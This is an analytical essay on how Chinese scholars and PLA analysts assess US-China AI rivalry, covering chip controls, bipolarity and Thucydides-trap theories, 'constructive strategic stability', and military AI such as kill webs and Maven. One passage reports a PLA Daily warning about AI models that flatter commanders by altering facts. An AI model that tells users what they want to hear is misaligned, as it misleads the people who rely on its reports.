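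Cai examines public distrust in the most detail. She describes Americans as adopting AI rapidly but anxiously, while trusting neither the companies nor the government. But she warns Guancha.cn's readers against treating protests over data centres as a rejection of AI. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and tax breaks for distant companies, and many of them may still support American AI development. In Utah, opponents of one data centre were accused of links to China, but their accusers later conceded that they could not support the claim. Cai sees this as using a national security story to hide a local conflict of interest.

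Later polling supports her on distrust, though the distrust doesn't divide neatly by party. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties. Distrust on that scale could slow construction or lead to new rules.

Cai finds less division between Republicans and Democrats than a Chinese reader might hope for. Both want the United States to win, but Republicans fear that early regulation would make it lose to China, while Democrats fear that a lack of regulation would cause a public backlash and harm innovation later. She sees similar differences of priority inside the government, where the Defense Department concentrates on worst cases and the Commerce Department also has to consider lost markets. Companies split according to their business. Nvidia wants to keep selling all but its most advanced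 chips to China, whereas Anthropic supports strict controls. Lu and Cai Yue take the partisan conflict more seriously. They point out that Republicans have made AI regulation part of the culture war, and they worry that a small group hostile to regulation now makes the decisions without proper technical assessment.

Some of the other weaknesses on these lists are financial. Chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD invest in OpenAI, which spends the money on their computing power, and Peng thinks this circular pattern risks overheating. In late November 2026 the Bank of England also called AI financing "circular", "complex" and "opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Tighter visa rules are another concern, because about 70% of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad and around 38% have a Chinese background, according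 to figures that Lu and Cai Yue cite.

### How far behind China is

Lu and Cai Yue give one of the more optimistic accounts. They write that China has caught up with the United States in some respects, such as the cost of training and the building of open-source communities, and is ahead in places. They cite DeepSeek's R1, which they say needed about a twentieth as much computing power to train as GPT-4. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost two years before R1, and training had become more efficient everywhere by then, so the comparison overstates what China in particular had achieved.

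Huang called the contest a "stalemate" in September 2025. The two countries were in the same technological generation, with the United States ahead in general-purpose models and chip design and China strong in industrial uses. Huang also complained that some Chinese experts had developed "blind" confidence in their country's ability to innovate. Huang's team had spent two years visiting research institutes and companies in the regions around Hong Kong and Shanghai, and found that scientists and managers rated Chinese technology much lower than public discussion suggested, placing most industries at a medium level.

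Estimates of America's lead depend heavily on what they measure. In March 2026 Luo put the lead in the most advanced language models at about seven months, but gave the United States 75% of the world's computing capacity for training and running AI, against China's 15%, according to Caixin. The gap in private investment is wider still. Peng, using Stanford University's figures for 2024, put American private investment in AI at about 12 times China's. Niu used the 2025 figures of $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23. As Cai cautions, these totals exaggerate the overall gap because they leave out Chinese government funds, but the ratio for private investment still nearly doubled in the year of the Action Plan.

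By August 2026 Cai thought the gap in models had narrowed. She cited Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had alarmed Washington, but noted that its developers had acknowledged in their technical report that it trailed the strongest American models. Luo's estimate of a lead measured in months still held in December 2026, when the best Chinese models were some months behind. The leading American companies also had stronger models that they had not released.

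In a June 2026 essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Lu Chuanying contrasts an American path, which concentrates resources on ever more capable models, with a Chinese one, which spreads AI through the economy as infrastructure. He calls both rational and declines to rank the two countries. In his view, the American path could stall if its chosen technique stops improving, while the Chinese one is hard to coordinate and has no predictable date for a breakthrough. Eight months earlier, writing in Chinese, he and Cai Yue had called American decoupling short-sighted and accused Washington of seeking unipolar hegemony. The June essay is softer, perhaps because it is in English or because it appeared after the two presidents met in Beijing in May.

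### Whether pressure helps China

Cai argues in the Guancha.cn interview that American pressure may force China to improve but will not do so automatically. In her sequence, pressure raises costs, then leads to substitution and perhaps eventually a leap in capability, with a possible long-term change in the whole technological ecosystem. For this to happen, she says, China must advance in frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and the global reach of its products at the same time. If Chinese companies and local governments merely duplicate one another's projects or make inferior substitutes, pressure could entrench the gap.

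Cai's claim is more careful than the familiar one that sanctions always backfire, and she identifies what could go wrong on the Chinese side. But she gives no dates or measurements for the stages, so higher costs and a search for substitutes would fit her forecast and a forecast that China never makes the leap equally well.

Lu and Cai Yue are more hopeful. They expect open-source development to let China overtake by "changing lanes", because the chip embargo cannot stop developers from distributing code and model parameters online. This is true only of distribution, since a company still needs chips to train its next model and serve its customers. Cai's version of the argument avoids this problem. She argues that Washington should fear that further restrictions on Chinese models will turn a chase after closed American models into a contest built around open ones, in which the speed of adoption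 matters as well as the best score.

Huang and Cai disagree most clearly about basic research, which Cai considers necessary for any leap. Huang thinks China has a comparative disadvantage in original discovery because its scholarly tradition prizes useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. Huang would rather the state created demand for AI products than spent disproportionately on research. Huang also warns against seeking full autonomy in AI, since a country whose strength is commercialisation needs open markets. If Huang is right, American pressure harms China both by closing markets and by tempting it into a costly pursuit of independence.

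The two Shanghai reports, written for companies expanding abroad, are more practical. In June 2026 Peng still saw value in investing in the United States, where Chinese companies could hire leading researchers and use the results at home, although security reviews and visa rules made this harder. Niu warned companies not to redesign their systems around American chips just because Washington had begun to license them, since those that did would be stuck if it tightened the rules again. If companies follow that advice, even relaxing the controls would do little to make them rely on American chips again.

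### The forecasts in late 2026

Niu's warning came true fastest. In the July 2026 report, Niu described American policy as a cycle of restricting, relaxing and restricting again, and warned that computing centres outside the United States could fall under American rules if they contained American technology. Less than four months later, the remote-access rule targeted Chinese companies' use of such centres, though Niu had partly been describing a pattern that was already visible.

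Xiao's expectation of a minimally regulated American market held only in part. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 and sent Congress proposals for a single national framework in March 2026. Legislators in 45 states still introduced 1,561 AI bills in the first three months of 2026, according to Cai and Wang. In July, Illinois adopted the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Xiao had also reported a 100% tariff on all imported chips as settled policy, but the January 2026 tariff that Niu describes was 25% and covered far fewer chips.

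Lu and Cai Yue were least accurate on diplomacy. In October 2025 they thought that cooperation on AI between the two governments would be extremely difficult, and put their hopes in contacts between scholars. Xiao and colleagues note that in May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. This was a small step, but it came sooner than Lu and Cai Yue had suggested. They had also described American policy as moving towards a total blockade of algorithms, computing power and talent, but the H200 decision three months later eased restrictions. Their portrayal of leading models as still focused on generating language, with limited practical use, was also soon outdated, as Anthropic developed Mythos about six months later.

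These scholars write less openly about why Washington distrusts China. Xiao's 2025 essay, both of Cai's texts and the article by Lu and Cai Yue explain American policy through ideology, commercial interest or the pursuit of hegemony. None responds to the plan's complaint about Chinese companies and surveillance standards. Cai acknowledges that foreign users considering Chinese models worry about data security, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but she doesn't mention political censorship, even though the White House ordered tests of Chinese models for it. Scholars at Chinese universities would find it hard to discuss censorship in print, but foreign governments choosing between American and Chinese systems are likely to raise it.

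## Chinese theories of a two-power world and the Thucydides trap

Most of the scholars who assessed the AI Action Plan looked for domestic causes in ideology, business interests or Trump himself. Chinese specialists in international relations theory ask more generally whether any American government in the same position would try to hold China back. If so, a change of president will not end the chip controls, and China should plan for permanent restrictions.

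### Yan Xuetong's digital bipolarity

Yan Xuetong, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has developed the best-known Chinese theory of a two-power world. Years before the US chip controls, he expected bipolarity, a system in which two states are far stronger than all others. Yan (2015) wrote in *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One* that the world's centre of gravity was shifting from Europe to East Asia and that China and the United States were becoming the two poles.

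Yan (2020), in *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*, dated the start of the rivalry to 2019 and explained why he expected it to differ from the Cold War. He argued that digital technology has given states new ways to protect themselves, grow rich and win international support. In his view, cybersecurity is becoming the core of national security, and the digital economy accounts for a fast-growing share of output in the major powers. He concluded that competition in cyberspace matters more to the two leading powers than competition over territory.

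Ideology matters less in Yan's account because it does not improve a country's technology. He defines the Cold War narrowly, as a contest in which each side tried to convert other countries to its own political system. In an essay for China-US Focus, he argues that neither side can win a digital contest that way.

Yan explained the economics at a press briefing in June 2023. In *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*, he compares data with oil. Oil runs out, but data accumulate with use. Data are worth little until someone processes them and sells the resulting services, and as they accumulate, processing them takes better chips. A country with worse chips therefore gets richer more slowly and cannot close the gap. Yan thinks American policy aims at this result, which is why the rivalry centres on a single product, chips. His view of American aims is close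 to Sullivan's 2022 statement about keeping as large a lead as possible.

Some of Yan's supporting claims are weaker. He told the journalists that neither superpower would have passed laws about a specific product during the Cold War. But Western governments ran a joint embargo, known as CoCom, that kept advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc. He also took the "small yard" to mean a small group of technologically strong countries with a wall to keep China out, whereas the Biden administration meant a short list of technologies.

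Yan's main prediction in 2020 was an "uneasy peace", with no direct war between the great powers and few proxy wars, but many broken agreements, cyberattacks and a growing separation of the two countries' technology. He thought the two-power structure would last at least two decades. In *Avoiding War, but Always Worried* (2021), he attributed the low risk of war to nuclear deterrence and the new digital sources of wealth. In *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age* (2020), he expected most other countries to hedge by keeping up ties with both powers. He also expected each country's choice of communications technology to largely determine how China and the United States treated it.

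### Yan's forecasts for AI

By 2026 AI had a much larger place in the theory. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) summarises part of a new book of forecasts. Yan writes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, may be no less severe than a nuclear winter. He expects China and the United States to compete for dominance in AI while agreeing on rules to keep it from causing a catastrophe. They would negotiate these rules mainly with each other and then promote them to other countries, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear non-proliferation.

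Yan also expects an intense arms race in AI-enabled weapons, but thinks war will become less likely as China catches up. He argues that unequal rivals use different strategies because the stronger one wants a quick victory and the weaker one a long struggle. Equal rivals respond in kind and so understand each other better. His historical evidence is that the early Cold War was more dangerous than its later years. The pattern broadly holds, but a serious war scare came in 1983, after the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity.

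Yan thinks rivals of similar strength also copy each other. He describes the CHIPS Act subsidies as imitating China's mix of government support and market incentives.

Yan's 2020 claim that ideology was no longer the main driver of rivalry has become harder to defend. In 2026 he listed 2015 to 2024 as one of the periods of severe ideological conflict between the two countries. He accounts for this by arguing that ideological differences persist and leaders choose whether to fight over them. That is plausible, but it makes the decline of ideology depend on leaders' choices at least as much as on technology. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of Western writing, also finds that officials and commentators treat AI as vital to both ideological competition and national security.

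By his own count, 82.3% of his predictions for the decade to 2023 came true. The new ones will be harder to score, because he qualifies most of them with "may". He discusses at length how future American presidents could reverse policy, but assumes Chinese policy will be continuous and doesn't mention who might lead China in 2035.

### The Thucydides trap

The ancient Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, generalised this into the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In *Destined for War* (2017) he counted 16 such rivalries over five centuries, 12 of which ended in war. Allison and Yan both explain policy by the balance of power, but Allison expects more danger as the gap between the two powers closes, while Yan expects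 less.

Xi has used the phrase "Thucydides trap" for over a decade. In Seattle in 2015, he said that the trap did not exist, but that great powers could create one for themselves through repeated miscalculation. In November 2024, he told Biden that it was not a historical inevitability. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, he asked Trump whether their countries could overcome it and create "a new paradigm of major-country relations", the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Gerui Wang, 2026) reports that he answered in Washington that September that the trap "can be overcome". Xi has consistently presented war as the result of bad decisions, which both governments can avoid.

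A critique published by Australia's Lowy Institute argues that by invoking the trap, Beijing presents itself as the responsible party, implies that the United States is the one likely to fall into it, and reduces the options to cooperation or confrontation. The first two points are persuasive, but the third is less so because Beijing's formula for the relationship since May 2026 explicitly allows for limited competition.

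Other writers reject the trap as an American way of seeing China. Powell, an Australian commentator writing on the Chinese portal NetEase, calls it the dominant prism through which Washington viewed Beijing. Powell also calls the theory deterministic, which overstates it, since a quarter of Allison's cases ended peacefully. A commentary from Fudan University refers to the "so-called" trap. Diao Daming of Renmin University did not name the trap but objected to the same reasoning in the People's Daily after the May summit. Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* translates Diao as saying that basing American policy on strategic competition misreads China's development.

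Some Chinese scholars take the Thucydides trap seriously and base policy ideas on it. Shen Yi of Fudan University says that an earlier slogan, the "new type of major-country relations", was an attempt to avoid the historical pattern of conflict between rising and established powers, though Washington never fully accepted it. Wang Ziyuan's *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (2025) describes a digital security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself alarm the other. On this view, conflict is avoidable, and reassurance could reduce the risk.

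Wang Jisi, a veteran America specialist at Peking University, is more pessimistic. The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025) reports that he put the chance of a military conflict between China and the United States within ten years at 30%. He recommends dialogue and patience over Taiwan, but doubts that the two countries will trust each other more if they know each other better, noting that some of the most influential American hawks know China well.

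### What "constructive strategic stability" means

Xi proposes to escape the trap through a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Strategic stability was originally a nuclear term for a situation in which neither side can gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Chinese scholars writing for Brookings still use it that way when they worry that American missile defences could stop the few Chinese warheads that survived an attack.

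The new phrase covers the whole relationship. After the May summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained it as four kinds of stability: "positive", with cooperation as the mainstay; "healthy", with competition kept within limits; "constant", with manageable differences; and "lasting", with an expectation of peace. He said lasting stability requires each side to respect the other's political system, core interests and right to development. This definition is settled official language, since People's Daily's *China and the U.S. advance the constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability* (2026) repeated it just before Xi's September visit.

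Chinese commentators apply the phrase directly to technology. A Zhong Sheng commentary in the People's Daily, translated by Tracking People's Daily, says competition should resemble athletics more than boxing, and that nobody should seek an advantage by tying a competitor's hands and feet. Shen Yi says Washington cannot talk about stability while broadening what counts as national security in technology. By that standard, the chip controls breach the agreement, even though the phrase doesn't mention them.

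Washington accepted the words but not this interpretation. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* reports that in May the White House said the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", and describes the echo of Xi's phrase as a significant diplomatic win for Beijing. By September the formula was "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The addition of "respect" matters to Beijing because Wang Yi had listed China's core interests and its right to develop under that term.

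Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), points out in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026) that the two governments had not agreed on a description of their relationship for more than a decade. He thinks the phrase they finally agreed on describes a new equilibrium, though many in Washington dismissed it as empty words. The remote-access rule of November 2026 supports the sceptics, at least on chips, since the agreement did not prevent it.

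Wu Xinbo of Fudan University sees a more practical benefit in stability, which he says "wins time and space for our development". On this view, negotiation is partly a way to become self-reliant, because a calmer relationship gives Chinese companies more time to replace American technology.

### Two poles or many

The Chinese government's official position is that the world is becoming multipolar, with several centres of power, rather than bipolar. Two days before the May summit, CGTN (2026) carried a commentary promising a multipolar balance beyond "the binary choices of the past". One reason for this position is diplomatic. After Trump described his October 2025 meeting with Xi as a "G2", Wang Jisi said that China would not accept the term because it appeals to no other country and could marginalise developing ones.

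Wang Jisi also denies that the world is bipolar. He calls it a system of "two superpowers and many strong powers", because the American alliances have weakened, China has few allies, and most countries want good relations with both. Much of his disagreement with Yan is about definitions. Yan counts the states that are far stronger than the rest, while Wang Jisi also looks for opposing blocs. They agree that China and the United States are the two strongest states and that other states hedge between them. Yan also rejects the idea of a G2. In ThePrint's *There can never be a ‘G2’ with US & China* (2026), he says the two countries are too busy competing over AI and cyberspace to lead the world together.

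Other Chinese writers combine multipolarity with the idea of a two-power world. A report on the CISS website calls multipolarity a consensus view but describes competition between China and the United States as the core dynamic of the changing order. Da Wei and Zhou Wuhua used the phrase "dual-core multipolarity" in the title of a journal article, listed in CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). The phrase fits the official language while giving the two largest powers a special place.

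AI gives reason to doubt that the world has two equal poles. Shen and Dong (2026), in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% and say in their title that the two countries are running side by side. But Luo Zhiheng estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity, China 15%, and all other countries 10%. So even if there are two poles in model performance, the distribution of computing capacity is closer to unipolar.

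AI may also spread too widely for two countries to dominate it. A developer in any country can use an open-weight model without joining either side. Yan's own example of Ukraine supports this view. He told his audience in New Delhi that European help in cyberspace had partly offset Russia's conventional advantage, and Europe is not one of his two poles. His best reply is that a country without advanced chips still depends on whoever can supply them.

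### Da Wei on strategic decoupling

In *Strategic Decoupling and Its Implications for US-China Relations*, Da Wei (2025) defines strategic decoupling as each country playing a diminishing part in the other's long-term development strategy. The two can keep trading as this happens. Strategic decoupling leads to what he calls psychological decoupling, in which officials and the public accept a worse relationship and lose interest in repairing it.

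His example is the July 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Chinese companies that relied on American chips welcomed it, but others in China called it an attempt to restore dependence and wanted to stay with domestic research. He adds that many Chinese now see American pressure as an "unexpected blessing" that spurred innovation, though he doesn't measure the effect. He warns that the weaker side in a rivalry often harms itself more through fearful policies than the stronger side harms it through pressure.

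Da expected decoupling to make both governments less willing to negotiate in the short term. He was largely wrong, as the two governments reached a truce within three months and their presidents visited each other's capitals in 2026. By April of that year, according to the Yenching Academy's *China-US Relations* (2026), Da was speaking of "mutual assured disruption", a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This idea explains the talks better, because two governments that want to depend less on each other still have to bargain while each can badly damage the other's economy.

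### Testing the theories against events

Yan's theory fits the broad history of the chip controls. American administrations of both parties restricted Chinese access to digital technology, as he would expect, and the two countries' chip industries have continued to separate. But the Huawei restrictions were already in place when he published in 2020, so part of his forecast described what had already happened. In 2023 he also presented domestic supply chains as China's answer to exclusion, although China's 2014 chip plan came before most of the restrictions.

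A balance-of-power theory is less useful for explaining individual decisions. Trump loosened the rules for some Nvidia chips in 2025 and early 2026 and tightened others that November, though the balance of power changed little. The Thucydides trap doesn't explain these decisions well either, because if fear of a rising China drove the controls, they should have become steadily stricter as Chinese models improved. Nvidia's commercial interests and China's control of rare earths explain the reversals better.

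Yan's prediction that third countries will hedge widely looks right, but almost any behaviour short of a full alliance would count as hedging. CGTN reported that China's trade with the European Union grew by nearly 15% in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that Europeans are not choosing sides in trade. Japan and the Netherlands, however, adopted chip controls equivalent to the American ones, which fits poorly with the official Chinese picture of independent centres of power. Yan's forecasts for 2035 are more specific. He expects that Brazil will probably choose Chinese technical standards and Japan American ones, but it is too early to check either forecast.

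The two powers have achieved little in arms talks. The AI dialogue that the presidents agreed to start in May 2026 fits Yan's expectation that the two powers would deal with each other first, but agreeing to talk does not mean they will agree on rules. Beijing also suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which shows that it does not always put the fear of war first. In *What is nuclear order?*, Jiang (2026) doubts that the two-power model still applies even to nuclear weapons, because the rise of China, India and others has ended the order that Washington and Moscow once ran. Yan's comparison with non-proliferation has a further weakness, because few states could build a nuclear weapon and inspectors could look for the material, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run a copied AI model.

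The largest claims, about war, cannot be tested yet. The absence of war between China and the United States since 2020 is consistent with Yan's uneasy peace, Wang Jisi's 30% probability and Allison's trap, which some rivals escaped. Even a war would not show who was right, because Wang Jisi gave only a probability and Yan called the risk low without ruling war out.

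## How Chinese military analysts judge the American lead in military AI

Officers and engineers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), care more about how China could win a war with the United States than about whether one is likely. Most of those who compare the two countries' military AI think the United States is ahead. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, so its researchers learn about modern combat largely by studying other countries, above all the United States.

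### What intelligentized warfare means

PLA writers divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. Mechanization supplies enough modern weapons. Informatization connects them and turns what they detect into data. Intelligentization adds AI to sort the data, speed up decisions and let weapons act with less human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) write in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* that the PLA expects AI and autonomy to dominate the battlefield.

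Much of this writing concerns the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Sinking a ship, for example, requires a satellite to spot it, an analyst to identify it, a commander to choose a weapon and a crew to fire. If the enemy jams the satellite, the chain fails. PLA writers want to replace the chain with a "kill web", in which software switches to another sensor or launcher when one fails.

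Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in October 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, so those controls cannot have started the programme. That month, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war.

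*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's account of Chinese doctrine. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. Under "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to find weak points in the enemy's forces and strike them. The second concept resembles Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

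Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology see American military AI as both a standard to surpass and a danger. Professor Fu Wanjuan wants AI to put the PLA a generation ahead of the armed forces of developed countries. Shi Haiming and co-authors warn that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would have fewer reasons not to intervene abroad. In 2025, after Google loosened its limits on military uses of its AI, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against opening "Pandora's box". Wang and colleagues cite all three in a study that is mostly about the PLA's own plans for similar uses of AI.

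### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software recognise objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps military staffs choose targets. American forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻 said in *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* that this was the first time large AI models had worked at the centre of command.

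Chinese military researchers published their assessments within weeks. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, collected many of them in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology saw Maven as playing a part throughout the kill web, from combining intelligence and ranking targets to planning routes and teaming crewed aircraft with drones. Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, gave the software less credit. Kuang argued that years of spying, electronic collection, tracking of Iranian routines and rehearsal had supplied the data, and that a powerful algorithm is of little use with outdated information. If Kuang is right, part of the American lead comes from intelligence work, and China could not close the gap with better chips or models alone.

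Two of Kuang's colleagues at the academy, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, were more interested in how Iran had fought back. They noted that its cheap drones used up far more expensive American and Israeli interceptors. They recommended "systems guerrilla warfare", in which a weaker force attacks the connections between advanced weapons instead of trying to match each weapon with one of its own. Others listed further American weaknesses, including limited ammunition stocks and exposed forward bases.

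The Pentagon had already tried to counter China's advantage in numbers with its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. A contest in cheap drones does not obviously favour the United States, since China dominates the world drone market. Some of the Chinese authors whom Bresnick read, all writing before Replicator, thought that American forces had put off buying unmanned systems in large numbers until their existing ones could work together. They concluded that the PLA should settle common technical standards early.

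The most important lesson from the war in Iran may be that data centres are military targets. In April 2026 Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the PLA's National Defense University listed them with ports, pipelines and power plants as targets whose loss would weaken an entire force. A month later a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security argued that AI's growing role in choosing targets makes commercial cloud centres military targets too. The American analysts Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi wrote in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the war had probably taught Beijing the value of attacking data centres and space systems.

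The war is a poor test of these ideas. Graham notes that Chinese researchers mostly saw it as confirming what they already believed, and that there is no evidence the PLA has turned their conclusions into doctrine or purchases. Iran also had little capacity for destructive cyber or space attacks, so the campaign showed how American AI performs when its networks are largely intact. In a war, China would attack those networks much more heavily.

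The PLA's public message was also more political than technical. The Cipher Brief reports that the PLA posted on social media "five lessons" from the strikes, including the reality of superior firepower, the need for self-reliance and the danger of an "enemy within".

### What PLA authors think their own forces lack

Bresnick made the most detailed study of how Chinese experts see China's own problems with military AI. He searched China's main database of academic journals, found 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of those, defence industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had mixed or unknown affiliations.

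| Area | What the authors see as the problem | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some units keep records on paper, and exercises are a poor substitute for combat | Simulated data, and methods that learn from few examples |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones, and underwater sensing is weak | State funding, and large numbers of sensors to make up for quality |
| Networks | Links are too slow, carry too little data and are easy to jam | 5G, and networks that reorganise themselves |
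| Testing | Nobody can test a weapon in every situation, and the PLA lacks common standards | Shared standards, standard datasets and dedicated test sites |
| Trust | Users cannot see why a system recommends something, and doctored inputs can fool it | More rigorous testing, and caution in use |
| Chips | Data-fusion systems lack computing power, though few papers discuss chips | Domestic production |

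The authors thought the US military shared some of these problems. They pointed out that the US Air Force had suffered a cyberattack on its Predator and Reaper drones in 2011, and that low-flying hypersonic missiles can confuse American radars and infrared satellites. Bresnick thinks both militaries have trouble with trust, data and network security, but that poor sensors, standards and testing may hurt the PLA more.

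Some authors had reasons to exaggerate China's weaknesses. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese companies would find it "impossible" to obtain the most advanced foreign technology, and then asked for an industrial policy to fund them. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory described China's military AI as still in its infancy, which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement. Other authors may have understated the problems, because criticising the PLA in print can damage a career. To allow for this, Bresnick counted recommendations as signs of weakness even when the author admitted none. That may recover some muted criticism, but it also treats ordinary research proposals as admissions of weakness, even though a call for better drone links does not prove that the existing ones are bad.

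The complaint about data is better supported because researchers using different sources also found it. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers, and found that their authors also worried about scarce and poorly integrated real-world data. The worst shortages were underwater and in complex air combat. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. The number linking AI to training data or data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first six months of 2026.

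Lim adds that Xi's purges give officers a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and their false reports could end up in the data that military AI relies on. Disciplinary rules from late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units falsify. Yet none of the articles Lim found connects this pressure to AI. Lim says the writers may not see the connection or may be unable to print it. The danger is greatest for systems that depend on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and smaller for systems that rely less on officers' reports, such as those that track submarines with sonar.

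### Whether AI can make up for weak commanders

The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" to say that some of its officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants AI decision aids partly to compensate for such officers. They base this on more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including some for software to predict political events, suggest targets and coordinate more than 80 aircraft at once.

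Lim disagrees, at least about the PLA's stated position. The PLA Daily insists that a human commander must make the final decision because no machine can bear responsibility for war. Lim counted 45 articles saying this in 2018 and 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper therefore made the point slightly more often relative to its AI coverage, though keyword counts measure only how often it uses such language.

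On New Year's Eve 2024, a PLA Daily article said that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgement (The Star, *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). In June 2026, the newspaper warned about models that alter facts to suit their users (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). A commander who relied on such a model might receive little more than his own opinion.

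The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Lim suggests. A commander can keep formal authority while software decides which three options he sees, and the weaker the commander, the more those options will matter. The newspaper's articles are good evidence of who will be blamed for a bad decision, but the procurement requests are better evidence of how officers may come to make one.

### Matching the Americans, attacking their networks or setting limits

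One group of PLA writers wants to build better versions of what the Americans have. Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Science wrote in the PLA Daily that the Iran war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled kill webs. Chai Shan, a military writer on air power, calls intelligentized air combat inevitable and foresees groups of aircraft led by uncrewed ones under AI control, according to The Washington Times (2026). A US Air Force institute translated Chai's text and considers it close to orthodoxy. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 10, 2026* (2026) reports that the PLA may also be discussing a new field of "technological strategy" that gives AI priority.

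Tian and Wang Jianfei would put more effort into breaking the enemy's networks. The PLA seems to be working on this too. In its requests for proposals, Probasco and colleagues found a persistent interest in detecting American ships and submarines and in countering American satellites, including requests for AI tools to interfere with satellite communications. The two approaches compete for money but are otherwise compatible. If the PLA plans to attack American data centres, it must expect attacks on its own, and its engineers already worry about the computing centres and power plants that their AI depends on.

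Calls for limits come mostly from outside the military. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian warns that China and the United States could "win the race but lose security", because each treats the other's new systems as a reason to build more. Qi thinks the risk grows with the scale of the decision. In a single weapon, AI's effects are fairly contained. Across a theatre, a battle could move too fast for commanders to keep up, and an isolated incident could turn into a wider conflict. At the nuclear level, AI could help the stronger country find and destroy the weaker one's weapons, which might tempt the weaker country to use them before losing them.

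Qi proposes commitments not to use nuclear weapons first. China has had such a policy since 1964 and the United States has none, so Washington would have to concede more than Beijing. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun would instead build on the two presidents' November 2024 statement that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, and extend that principle to other strategic weapons.

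### Escalation and loss of control

Researchers disagree about how much the PLA itself worries about such dangers. Bresnick found that most of the writers he cites expected AI and related technologies to make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely and escalation harder to control. Some also feared that humans might lose control of the systems. A Lawfare author reviewed Chinese papers on AI and escalation and found that almost all of them predicted that AI would make crises harder to contain, including papers from the National University of Defense Technology and by scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little attention to escalation or uncontrolled AI, and suggest that these may be blind spots.

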